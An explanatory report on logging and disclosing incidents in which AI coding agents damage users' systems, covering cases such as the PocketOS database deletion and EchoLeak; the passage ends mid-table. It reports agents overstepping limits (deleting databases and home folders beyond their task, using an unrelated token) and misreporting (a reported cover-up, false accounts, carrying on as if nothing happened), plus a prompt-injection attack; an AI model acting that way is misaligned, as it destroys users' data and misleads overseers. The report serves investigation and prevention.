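# Incident reporting for AI agents: what developers should log and disclose when an agent changes a user's system

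## What is an AI agent incident?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer or online, rather than only producing text. The most familiar kind is the coding agent. A person describes a bug or a chore, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until the job is done. Coding agents, such as Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Cursor, have millions of users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. It notes that a single session may involve hundreds of file operations and commands on the user's machine, with the user's privileges.

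Some of those actions do damage that nobody asked for. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action contributed to harm, including loss of data or unauthorised change to a system. Such incidents are hard to investigate because several parties each run part of every action and can see only some of it.

### One action, from request to result

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear the old build files out of a project. The request reaches the model through the harness, the software that passes the model inputs, carries out its actions and returns the results. The harness adds standing instructions from a file in the project, notes on files that have changed, and the conversation so far. When a long conversation outgrows the space available, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that early instructions can get lost. Zhong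 and colleagues counted 28 reports in which an instruction was lost this way. The input the model acted on may therefore differ from what the user typed.

The model then produces a tool call, a single request to act. Here it would name a command-line tool and supply a command such as `rm -r build`, which deletes a folder called "build". No file changes until other software carries out the request. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division for OpenAI's models. The model usually runs on servers belonging to the model developer (the company that trained it) or to a cloud provider. When Claude Code runs locally and connects to Anthropic directly, Anthropic receives all the user's prompts and the model's outputs, including the text of the tool call. The company sees nothing of the user's disk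 except what the harness sends.

The harness then checks whether the agent has permission to run the command. The product maker, the company that builds the agent product, writes the harness. It may also be the model developer, as with Claude Code, or a different company, as when Cursor runs on an Anthropic model. The harness can run the command without review, refuse it, or ask a person or an automated reviewer to approve it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves file edits and shell commands. In its auto mode, in which interactive terminal sessions now start, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. OpenAI's Codex sends approval prompts to the user by default, but the user can send them to a reviewer agent instead or turn them off. Codex also has a separate sandbox, which OpenAI says determines what the agent can technically do, such as where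 it can write and whether it can reach the network.

Even an attentive human approver can judge only by the command. `rm -r build` is harmless in the project folder but could be disastrous in another one. Zhong and colleagues give a worse example, in which an agent runs the ordinary command for compiling a Rust program. The approval prompt shows a routine build, but a malicious component in the project reads the user's login key while the program compiles.

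Once the command has passed, the operating system executes it. By default, little distinguishes the deletion from one the user typed. If the action goes to an online service, such as a hosted database, the operator of that service executes it. The operator can see a request with a valid credential but not the conversation that led to it. Where the action is executed also affects whether it can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database or a live deployment.

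Claude Code on the web runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and the cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. In these cases, the developer operates the harness and the machine as well as the model, so it can access far more of the evidence than when an agent runs locally.

Last, the harness returns the command's output to the model and the cycle starts again. The model has only that output to judge what the command did, and a successful `rm` prints nothing, whether it deleted ten stale files or a user's thesis. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account of events in another 11%. By contrast, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, though that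 figure is probably too high because harm that nobody notices is seldom reported.

### The agent that broke its owner's computer

An early case, from 2024, had most of these layers but almost none of the checks. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had written his own agent. It was a few hundred lines of Python that ran commands from Anthropic's Claude on his laptop and sent back the output. He wanted to log in to his desktop computer from the laptop over SSH, the standard tool for remote access, but did not know the desktop's network address.

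According to Thomas Claburn's report for The Register, carried in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, the agent's first attempt to connect failed. It scanned the network, tried several other commands, found the desktop and logged in. It needed no password because the laptop already held the keys, and the account had full administrative rights. Shlegeris expected the agent to stop there, but it went on to inspect the system, install updates including a new Linux kernel, and edit the settings of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. It then rebooted the machine, which no longer started.

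The agent had full access from the moment it logged in, so it did not seize power as the headline suggests. Shlegeris was also partly to blame. According to his own post, quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes admin mode*, he had walked away and forgotten that the agent was running. He came back ten minutes later and was "amused enough to just let it continue".

Outsiders can follow the case in this detail because Shlegeris had a log and chose to talk about it. He was the agent's developer, its user, its deployer (the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access) and the owner of the broken computer. With commercial agents, those roles belong to different people, and it may be that none of them knows everything that happened.

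### What counts as an incident

The usual starting point is the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must fall under one of four heads:

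- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- "harm to property, communities or the environment"

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The definition does not require a malfunction, so an agent that worked as its maker intended can still cause an incident. Perset and Aranda's notes mention agentic systems, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the OECD wording to agents.

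Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but a near miss is the narrower category. An agent with standing permission to delete a company's only copy of its data is a hazard even when nothing happens. A near miss occurs if the agent issues the deletion command and a permission check stops it.

A near miss is harder to tell from an incident when the damage can be repaired. Of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took the user substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to reverse. A weekend spent rebuilding files from backups is surely harm. An unwanted edit that the user reverses with one command hardly counts, but the OECD definition sets no minimum level of harm.

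A software vulnerability differs from an incident because it is a flaw that somebody could exploit, and it can exist for years without hurting anyone. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, lists this as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm because nobody had documented harm to a customer. Mixing the two categories would distort any count. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed flaws make up 285 of the records, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The other 202 records are attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that the overall share of harmful records depends on what people publish, so it is not a failure rate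 for agents.

The OECD's definition of an incident counts intentional misuse as "use", so an agent that an outsider tricks into leaking passwords has caused an incident. There is still good reason to treat unprompted mistakes separately. Security advisories and threat reports already cover flaws and attacks, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder unprompted fits poorly into either. Kumar and colleagues found 92 records of failures with no attacker involved.

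An attack and an agent's own mistake can look identical afterwards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent later reads. Zhong and colleagues found this in 21 of their 290 reports. Either an attack or a mistake can leave an empty folder, and telling them apart requires some record of what the agent had read.

### Why most mistakes leave no public record

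The OECD's four categories of harm do not mention data, so lost files have to count as harm to "property". Perset and Aranda read that word broadly enough to include financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a website that collects and classifies news stories, also applies it broadly. It classes the loss of a photographer's files as harm to property in *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (OECD, 2025), and does the same for deleted code in *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (OECD, 2025). These labels carry limited authority because an AI system generated the explanations and the OECD says they are not its official view. But this reading is natural, and it would cover many small events that never appear on the site.

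One reason is that the monitor draws on reputable news outlets, as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, although the OECD plans to accept direct submissions. A wiped drive can make the news, but an overwritten configuration file almost never will, and its owner is more likely to complain on the product's bug tracker. Bug trackers were the source of 205 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports. Finding safety failures this way takes a lot of filtering. The researchers behind *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started with 16,586 issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and were left with 547 safety failures after discarding setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs.

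Users never complain about some agent mistakes because they don't notice them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found agents modifying unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, often while appearing to have finished the job. These test results don't show how often this happens in everyday use, but they suggest that a user who checks only whether the task was done will miss some of these changes.

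Even a publicized incident may not be entered promptly. The photographer lost the drive on 27 November 2025, but the AI Incident Database (2026), a separate public collection, did not create its entry until 28 March 2026. Entries also tend to include little about causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning, which an investigator would often want first.

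### Three example events

Three invented events, each with real counterparts, cover most of the situations in which the questions of logging and disclosure arise.

**Event A: an agent deletes its own user's files.** Someone asks a coding agent on a home computer to clear a project's cache. The agent runs the command in the wrong place and deletes personal documents that have no backup. The user is also the deployer and the only victim. They can see that the files are gone, and perhaps find the session record on their machine, but they may not understand the record. The product maker may not know about the deletion.

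**In Event B, an agent working for a company wipes a production database, the live one that customers depend on, held by a hosting provider.** While doing a routine task, the agent finds a credential with broad permissions and sends the provider a valid deletion request. Five parties are connected to the loss: the model developer, the product maker, the company that deployed the agent, the hosting provider that carried out the request, and the company's customers. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a very similar event.

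**Event C: an agent changes software or data belonging to an outsider.** A company's agent traces a bug to an open-source library that a volunteer maintains. The agent is using an employee's account that has permission to edit the library, so it edits it without asking. The volunteer is an affected third party, meaning someone outside the arrangement between developer, deployer and user. They have not agreed to anyone's terms of service, have no record of the agent's run, and may not know that an agent made the change.

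A near miss of type C has already happened in testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute declared a security incident after an agent it was testing tried to get code accepted by an outside maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm, Scientific American reported.

### Notification, report and public disclosure

People often use "reporting" to cover notification, reports and public disclosure, which have different audiences. Notification means telling those directly affected. A report goes, often in confidence, to an authority or a shared reporting body. Public disclosure means publishing an account for everyone. Shlegeris's post was a public disclosure, and he had nobody to notify because the broken computer was his own.

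Event B could call for all three, each with different contents. The company's customers need to know which of their records are gone and whether they will get them back. An investigator would need the agent's full trace, the ordered record of its run with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results, but customers have little use for it. A published account might describe the chain of errors and leave out the customers' names and the company's code.

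CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting of AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems by features such as who submits and who receives the reports, whether the reporter stays anonymous and whether near misses count.

The OECD's common framework is meant to let anyone report an incident, including the developer, a user or an affected outsider. Perset and colleagues list 29 items for such a report, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The name and version of the AI system are optional. That makes sense for the volunteer in event C, who may be unable to find them out, but it also means that a report can be complete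 without identifying the agent.

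## What has happened when deployed agents changed users' systems?

Most of what outsiders know about the damage agents do in everyday use comes from the people who lost something. They post on X, Reddit or a support forum, journalists cover a few of the posts, and the company involved occasionally replies. PocketOS is the best-documented case because the customer and its hosting provider both published long accounts, though the two disagree about the credential and the backups.

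### PocketOS: a database gone in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to run bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for the company in staging, the environment where developers try out changes before customers see them. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, required a token, in effect a password for software, to delete the disk. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion request. The disk held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

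Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of them. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He published his account on X on 25 April. By 30 April it had more than 6.8 million views (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

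The first disagreement is about the token. Crane says the company had created it only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned him it could also delete live data. He says every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists narrower tokens, which work only in one workspace or one project, and says this one had access to the whole account, the broadest kind available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both men therefore agree that the token had enough access to delete the data. But Railway's narrower tokens mainly limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do, so that a token for editing domains could never delete a disk. Only one of the options Abdelwahab lists, the one meant for third-party apps, has permissions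 that fine.

The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation to show that its volume backups sat on the same disk as the data, so deleting one deleted both. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, and that the agent's request only made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Both claims can be true. A customer who sees an empty list of backups and gets no answer from the host for 30 hours will reasonably conclude that the backups are gone.

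Railway has since changed the interface the agent used so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard, and customers can undo them. Crane also blamed Cursor, whose documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and said he had contacted lawyers. He quoted no reply from Cursor or Anthropic.

The agent's own explanation is the most quoted part of the story and the weakest as evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the disk, the agent wrote, in what Crane calls a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its instructions. Some of this can be verified. Crane says the rule the agent quoted matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. The deletion request is well supported, since Railway received it and Abdelwahab printed the same command that Crane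 did.

It is less clear why the agent deleted the disk. When a model explains an earlier action, it writes new text to fit the conversation, and the explanation may be plausible without being true. Abdelwahab repeats the story that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but this doesn't confirm it, because Railway saw only the request.

An agent's account of its actions can also be misleading. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr reported that a Replit coding assistant had deleted his company's live database and then tried to cover up the deletion. Gil (2026) recalls the case in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*.

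PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted a whole disk through Railway's own interface, because Railway keeps a snapshot for customers who want to reverse that kind of deletion. The safeguard doesn't apply when someone erases tables inside a database, since the disk is still in place. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had erased tables in a live database asked for the same rescue and was told that the two situations were very different.

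### A comparison command that emptied 22 tables

In July 2026, an agent emptied a database in this second way. A developer was reworking comparison pages on a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*).

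The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a scratch copy, called a shadow database, which it wipes and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the live database.

The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, the user accounts and the reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the saved history was out of date and did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and copies elsewhere, but had to rebuild the site and fill it again.

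In this case the agent itself alerted the developer. It wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then said that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer made the incident public on Reddit. Antipov does not say whether the developer worked out the technical cause independently or got it from the agent, and he quotes no response from Anthropic.

Antipov blames the access as much as the mistake, and recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human confirmation of dangerous commands. The first two would probably have prevented this loss. It is less clear that confirmation would have helped, because the word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison and the danger lay in one address later in the command. A developer who had already approved dozens of commands that afternoon could easily have approved this one.

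### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The September 2026 case also began with a cleanup. A developer was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the work went well. One task was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

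The project's existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows shortcuts that behave like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. A safe clean-up script removes the junctions without touching the folders they lead to. The agent's script instead left the junctions in place, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

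The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer counted 7,332 of them as part of the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 from the live project. The script also deleted files in the folder where Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, keeps a project's history. The developer had no current copy on a remote server, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

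This account rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, as TechRadar noted in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The total comes from the log of a script the agent had written, and the split between mirror and live files comes from the developer. A log showing where each deleted path led would have settled both figures. Still, the account is technically specific and the numbers add up. The mechanism is also ordinary, since scripts that follow links into the wrong folder were a hazard long before AI agents.

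Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can access, but Antipov points out that it works on Windows only with an added Linux environment. The sandbox might not have protected these files anyway, because an agent needs permission to change a project in order to repair it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: the developer confirms

In July 2026, several people reported losses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI confirmed that there was a problem. The best known, Matt Shumer, founder of the AI company OthersideAI, posted that the model had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer said he was running the model that day only because OpenAI's team had asked him to try its Ultra mode (InternetUA, *Видалив майже всі файли з комп’ютера відомого AI-підприємця*, 2026), so his case is not quite ordinary use.

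鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that a developer named Bruno Lemos wanted a small set of sample data for testing an app on his own machine. The agent produced the data and ran the tests, then began clean-up operations that nobody had requested and deleted his entire production database. It could not restore the data, but Lemos happened to have made a backup by hand about an hour earlier. Another developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files and had backups.

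Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, confirmed the reports and said the company was acting on them. OpenAI called the deletions rare, good-faith mistakes, according to Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*. It also found that the incidents usually required three conditions at once, one of which was that the user had given Codex full access to the machine, as 鹭羽 reports. No single victim could have found that pattern. However, this explanation makes users' settings part of the cause, and outsiders cannot check it without the cases behind it.

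OpenAI had described this risk two weeks before the launch in the model's system card, the document in which a developer explains how it tested a model and what it found. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) quotes the card's warning that the model tends to treat actions as permitted unless the user has clearly forbidden them. According to the card, this could lead the model to take destructive steps carelessly and to report its results deceptively.

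The card's main example comes from OpenAI's internal use. A user asked the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopping active processes and removing working files. It acknowledged only afterwards that unsaved work on one of those machines might be lost.

Shumer posted a screenshot of the agent's report that it had caused "a serious local data-loss incident" and that it had noticed the deletion and stopped it partway. The files were visibly missing, but the only evidence that the agent stopped the deletion was its own account, and the model's developer had just warned about misleading reports.

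### The television series that an agent probably did not delete

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, five weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. TV4, the broadcaster, postponed the season to 2027, and the editors had to start again from the surviving raw footage.

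There may have been no AI agent behind the reported deletion of a Swedish reality TV series. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said it was unclear what had happened and that the big problem was a failed backup. TV4 later said its investigation had found human error at the production company and no AI involvement, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

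Reports that an AI agent had deleted a TV show's entire season spread faster than the correction. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed on the first day, while Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* led with the claim that an agent was responsible. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) stated as fact in the body that AI had deleted the season, even though the article's subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

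TV4 has not published the evidence behind its finding, and it may prefer not to discuss its contractor's use of AI. But a named company reporting the result of an investigation is stronger evidence than anonymous sources, and nobody has produced a command, a log or even the name of the supposed agent. The case does not belong in a count of agent incidents unless new evidence emerges, though a count based on the first week's headlines would have included it.

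### How common are such events?

Nobody outside the companies that develop agents can say how often agents damage users' systems, and the companies themselves may not know. Calculating the rate requires the total number of agent runs and the number that did damage. Public sources give no figure for the first and only a poor estimate of the second.

Tests such as SWE-MISBEHAVIOR avoid the problem because the tester knows how many runs there were. But the tester also chooses the tasks, the permissions and the definition of damage, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. According to the GPT-5.6 card, as 李 quotes it, destructive actions should be rare, but the model goes beyond what the user intended more readily than GPT-5.5 did. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but a company cannot use it to estimate how often it will lose a database.

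Public collections contain real events, but their weakness is that they don't record the runs that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to look hard for such cases and present them as alarming, though that doesn't make them false. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains about half as many failures without an attacker, but the difference may be due only to where each team looked and what it chose to include.

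Even from a perfect list of 188 cases, readers could learn little about risk without knowing how many runs the agents had carried out. If the total were a million, about one run in 5,300 would have caused damage. If it were a billion, the figure would be one in 5.3 million. A business might reasonably ban agents from its servers at the first rate and give the risk little thought at the second.

The number of damaging runs is uncertain too, because many losses, including large ones, are reported only on support forums. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes losing about 240 GB after asking the agent to move a folder to another drive. Another writes that Codex went far beyond the project folder it was supposed to clean and deleted 700 GB. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, a Cursor user reported losing 1 TB of work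 files. Crane lost much less data, but he had a business in crisis, a dramatic story and an explicit wish for publicity, and he reached millions of readers.

Forum posts can also overcount incidents caused by agents, because the victim does not always know what did the damage. The person who started *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* had twice lost a code folder and everything around it without asking for a deletion, and asked whether the agent or a fault in macOS was the cause. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo told Railway that its built-in agent had deleted a database disk while looking into a connection error. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. The customer marked the request as solved with no public reply, so a reader cannot tell whether the safeguard failed, was added later,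 or worked as designed and the user approved the deletion.

A log can resolve such doubts quickly. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's reading of the log from a session in which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was meant to delete three project folders, but it ended with a stray `~/`, the shorthand for the user's entire home directory.

Some press stories also get basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which confuses the model developer with the product maker. Such errors matter to anyone comparing companies, because public databases rely heavily on the press. For example, the PocketOS entry on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page summarises what "reporting said" about the token.

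Journalists also favour stories in which the agent apologises. Two Tom's Hardware stories include the agent's contrite reply in their headlines, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the second of which quotes "Sorry, typo". The agent also acknowledged the damage in the PocketOS, Opus 5, junction and Shumer cases, sometimes without being prompted. These famous cases are almost certainly unrepresentative. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents usually carried on as if nothing had happened.

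The number of news stories about an agent doesn't show how dangerous it is, either. Claude appears in most of the stories above, but a popular agent can cause more accidents than an obscure one even if each run is safer. Users also give agents different work, and an agent with full access to a production server has more chances to do serious harm than one that suggests edits in a text editor.

Companies are better placed to measure how often agents do damage. A model developer or product maker can count runs on its own service, but it often cannot tell which ones did damage, because a folder deleted by mistake looks the same remotely as one the user wanted gone. It therefore depends on users to complain, and those complaints may then disappear from public view. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe reported that an agent had erased a project folder.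 A respondent apologised, said that Google's teams were investigating, and recommended filing a bug report through Antigravity, Google's coding product.

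## What must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's actions?

A log can list every file an agent deleted without showing why it deleted them. The agent may have misread the request, the harness may have run the command in the wrong folder, or the user may have approved something without knowing what it would do. The log's designers have to decide in advance which of these causes it should distinguish, because nobody can add a missing field after the deletion.

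### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to match the causes of agent incidents with records. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single one. They sort these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from the agent's design and training and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (roughly, the harness). Even a developer can struggle to trace a fault to one of these factors. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have done harm only in combination.

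Contextual factors are specific to the job: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent could use and what information it came across. Examples include the PocketOS token, which allowed far more than its owner realised, and a web page with hidden instructions.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In their example, an agent adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to understand that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. "Cognitive" here describes visible mistakes and doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

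Most incidents will involve more than one kind of cause. At PocketOS, the token contributed to the incident, and the agent's own account indicates that an unchecked guess did too. The model's training may also have made it too quick to remove obstacles, but no outsider can check that. Distinguishing these causes is useful because different parties can fix them. A customer can replace a token and a product maker can change the harness, but only the model developer can retrain the model.

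### Which information reveals which cause

Ezell and colleagues then list the information that an investigator would need, under three headings. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. System documentation and access cover how the developer built the agent, and the means to run it again. Tool information describes whatever the agent used to act, such as a browser, an account or a database. In plain words, they match information to causes as follows:

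| Kind of information | Items | Causes they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt; logs from parts of the harness | System |
| Activity logs | User's prompts; outside information given to the model | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Reasoning text; the model's responses and actions; times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation; change logs; the harness code and similar material | System |
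| System documentation and access | Exact version and settings; access to the model and system | All three, mainly through re-running the event |
| Tool information | Name and version; what the tool can do; its instructions; the access it needs; data it stores about the user; its state; its errors and limits | Contextual |

This categorization is a little too neat because it puts the user's prompts only under contextual factors, yet nobody can judge whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading it.

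Much of the material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include activity logs only in redacted form or as extracts that don't expose the user. By default, a report should contain the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings, and a basic description of each tool.

Developers and deployers should keep the rest and give it to investigators on request. That includes complete inputs and outputs for every component and change logs for each model version. It also includes, for each tool use, how the agent got access, what errors arose, and the tool's state before, during and after. After a severe incident, investigators might also need the harness code or direct access to the same model version to re-run the event.

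Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed or if the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. Some developers offer approved customers a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible. Other evidence, such as the libraries installed on the user's machine, never reaches the developer, and Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to send it voluntarily.

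### EchoLeak: how far public information goes

Ezell and colleagues try out their framework on EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025. The flaw let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

The official description of the flaw is one sentence long. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and describes it as a command injection that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in another public vulnerability database, still had the same sentence after an update on 3 November 2026. That may be enough for an administrator who only needs to know whether a product is affected, but it doesn't explain why the model followed instructions in an email.

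Ezell and colleagues could learn more from the longer account published by Aim Labs, the researchers who found the flaw. They identify a system factor, since Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. They also identify a contextual factor, since the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read.

Two explanations of the cognitive error remain possible. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. Microsoft would probably need to mark outside text more clearly for the model in the first case, and to use a model that refuses such commands in the second. To determine which happened, an investigator would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the outputs. To judge whether Microsoft's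 patch was adequate, the investigator would also need the change log for Copilot's defences.

EchoLeak should be easy to reconstruct, because researchers triggered the flaw deliberately and wanted to explain it. Outsiders have less information when an agent makes a mistake that nobody expected.

### Why the command is not enough

An investigator needs a log of the commands an agent ran to change files, but as the `rm -r build` example showed, the text of a command isn't enough to determine what it did.

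The same command text can have very different effects, as OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions shows. In Thibault Sottiaux's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the address of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. An instruction to delete `$HOME` removes some scratch files if the change has taken effect, and almost all the user's files if it hasn't.

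The dangerous part of an action is sometimes in a script rather than in the command that runs it. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a user describes asking an agent to package some files for release. The agent wrote a packaging script and ran it with a command that included a source folder, a zip file and a version number. But by default the script wrote its output to the folder where the user kept daily notes and projects, and it emptied that folder before copying anything in.

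Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in the filters that harnesses use to block dangerous commands. In 52 of their 290 reports, a filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but erased the user's home folder because it left the tilde unquoted.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) offers two measures of a record's completeness. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct each one. A log that includes a database call but omits the query and the returned data has good coverage but poor fidelity. For file operations, even a log of the complete command may have poor fidelity.

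### A worked record of one deletion

The following example is a version of Event A, in which an agent deletes its own user's files. All names, numbers and versions are illustrative.

Dana asks a coding agent to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files. Months earlier, Dana had run short of space, moved the cache to a second drive called `/data`, and left a link named `cache` in the project. The drive has since filled up with photographs for clients. The agent runs `rm -r cache/*`, a command to delete everything in the folder. The operating system follows the link and deletes both the cache files and the photographs.

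`rm -r cache` would have removed the link and none of the files, even though it looks more drastic. A reviewer who didn't know about the link would have had no reason to prefer that command.

A useful record of this one tool call would look something like this:

| Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Run and call identifiers | Run 7f3a, call 41 |
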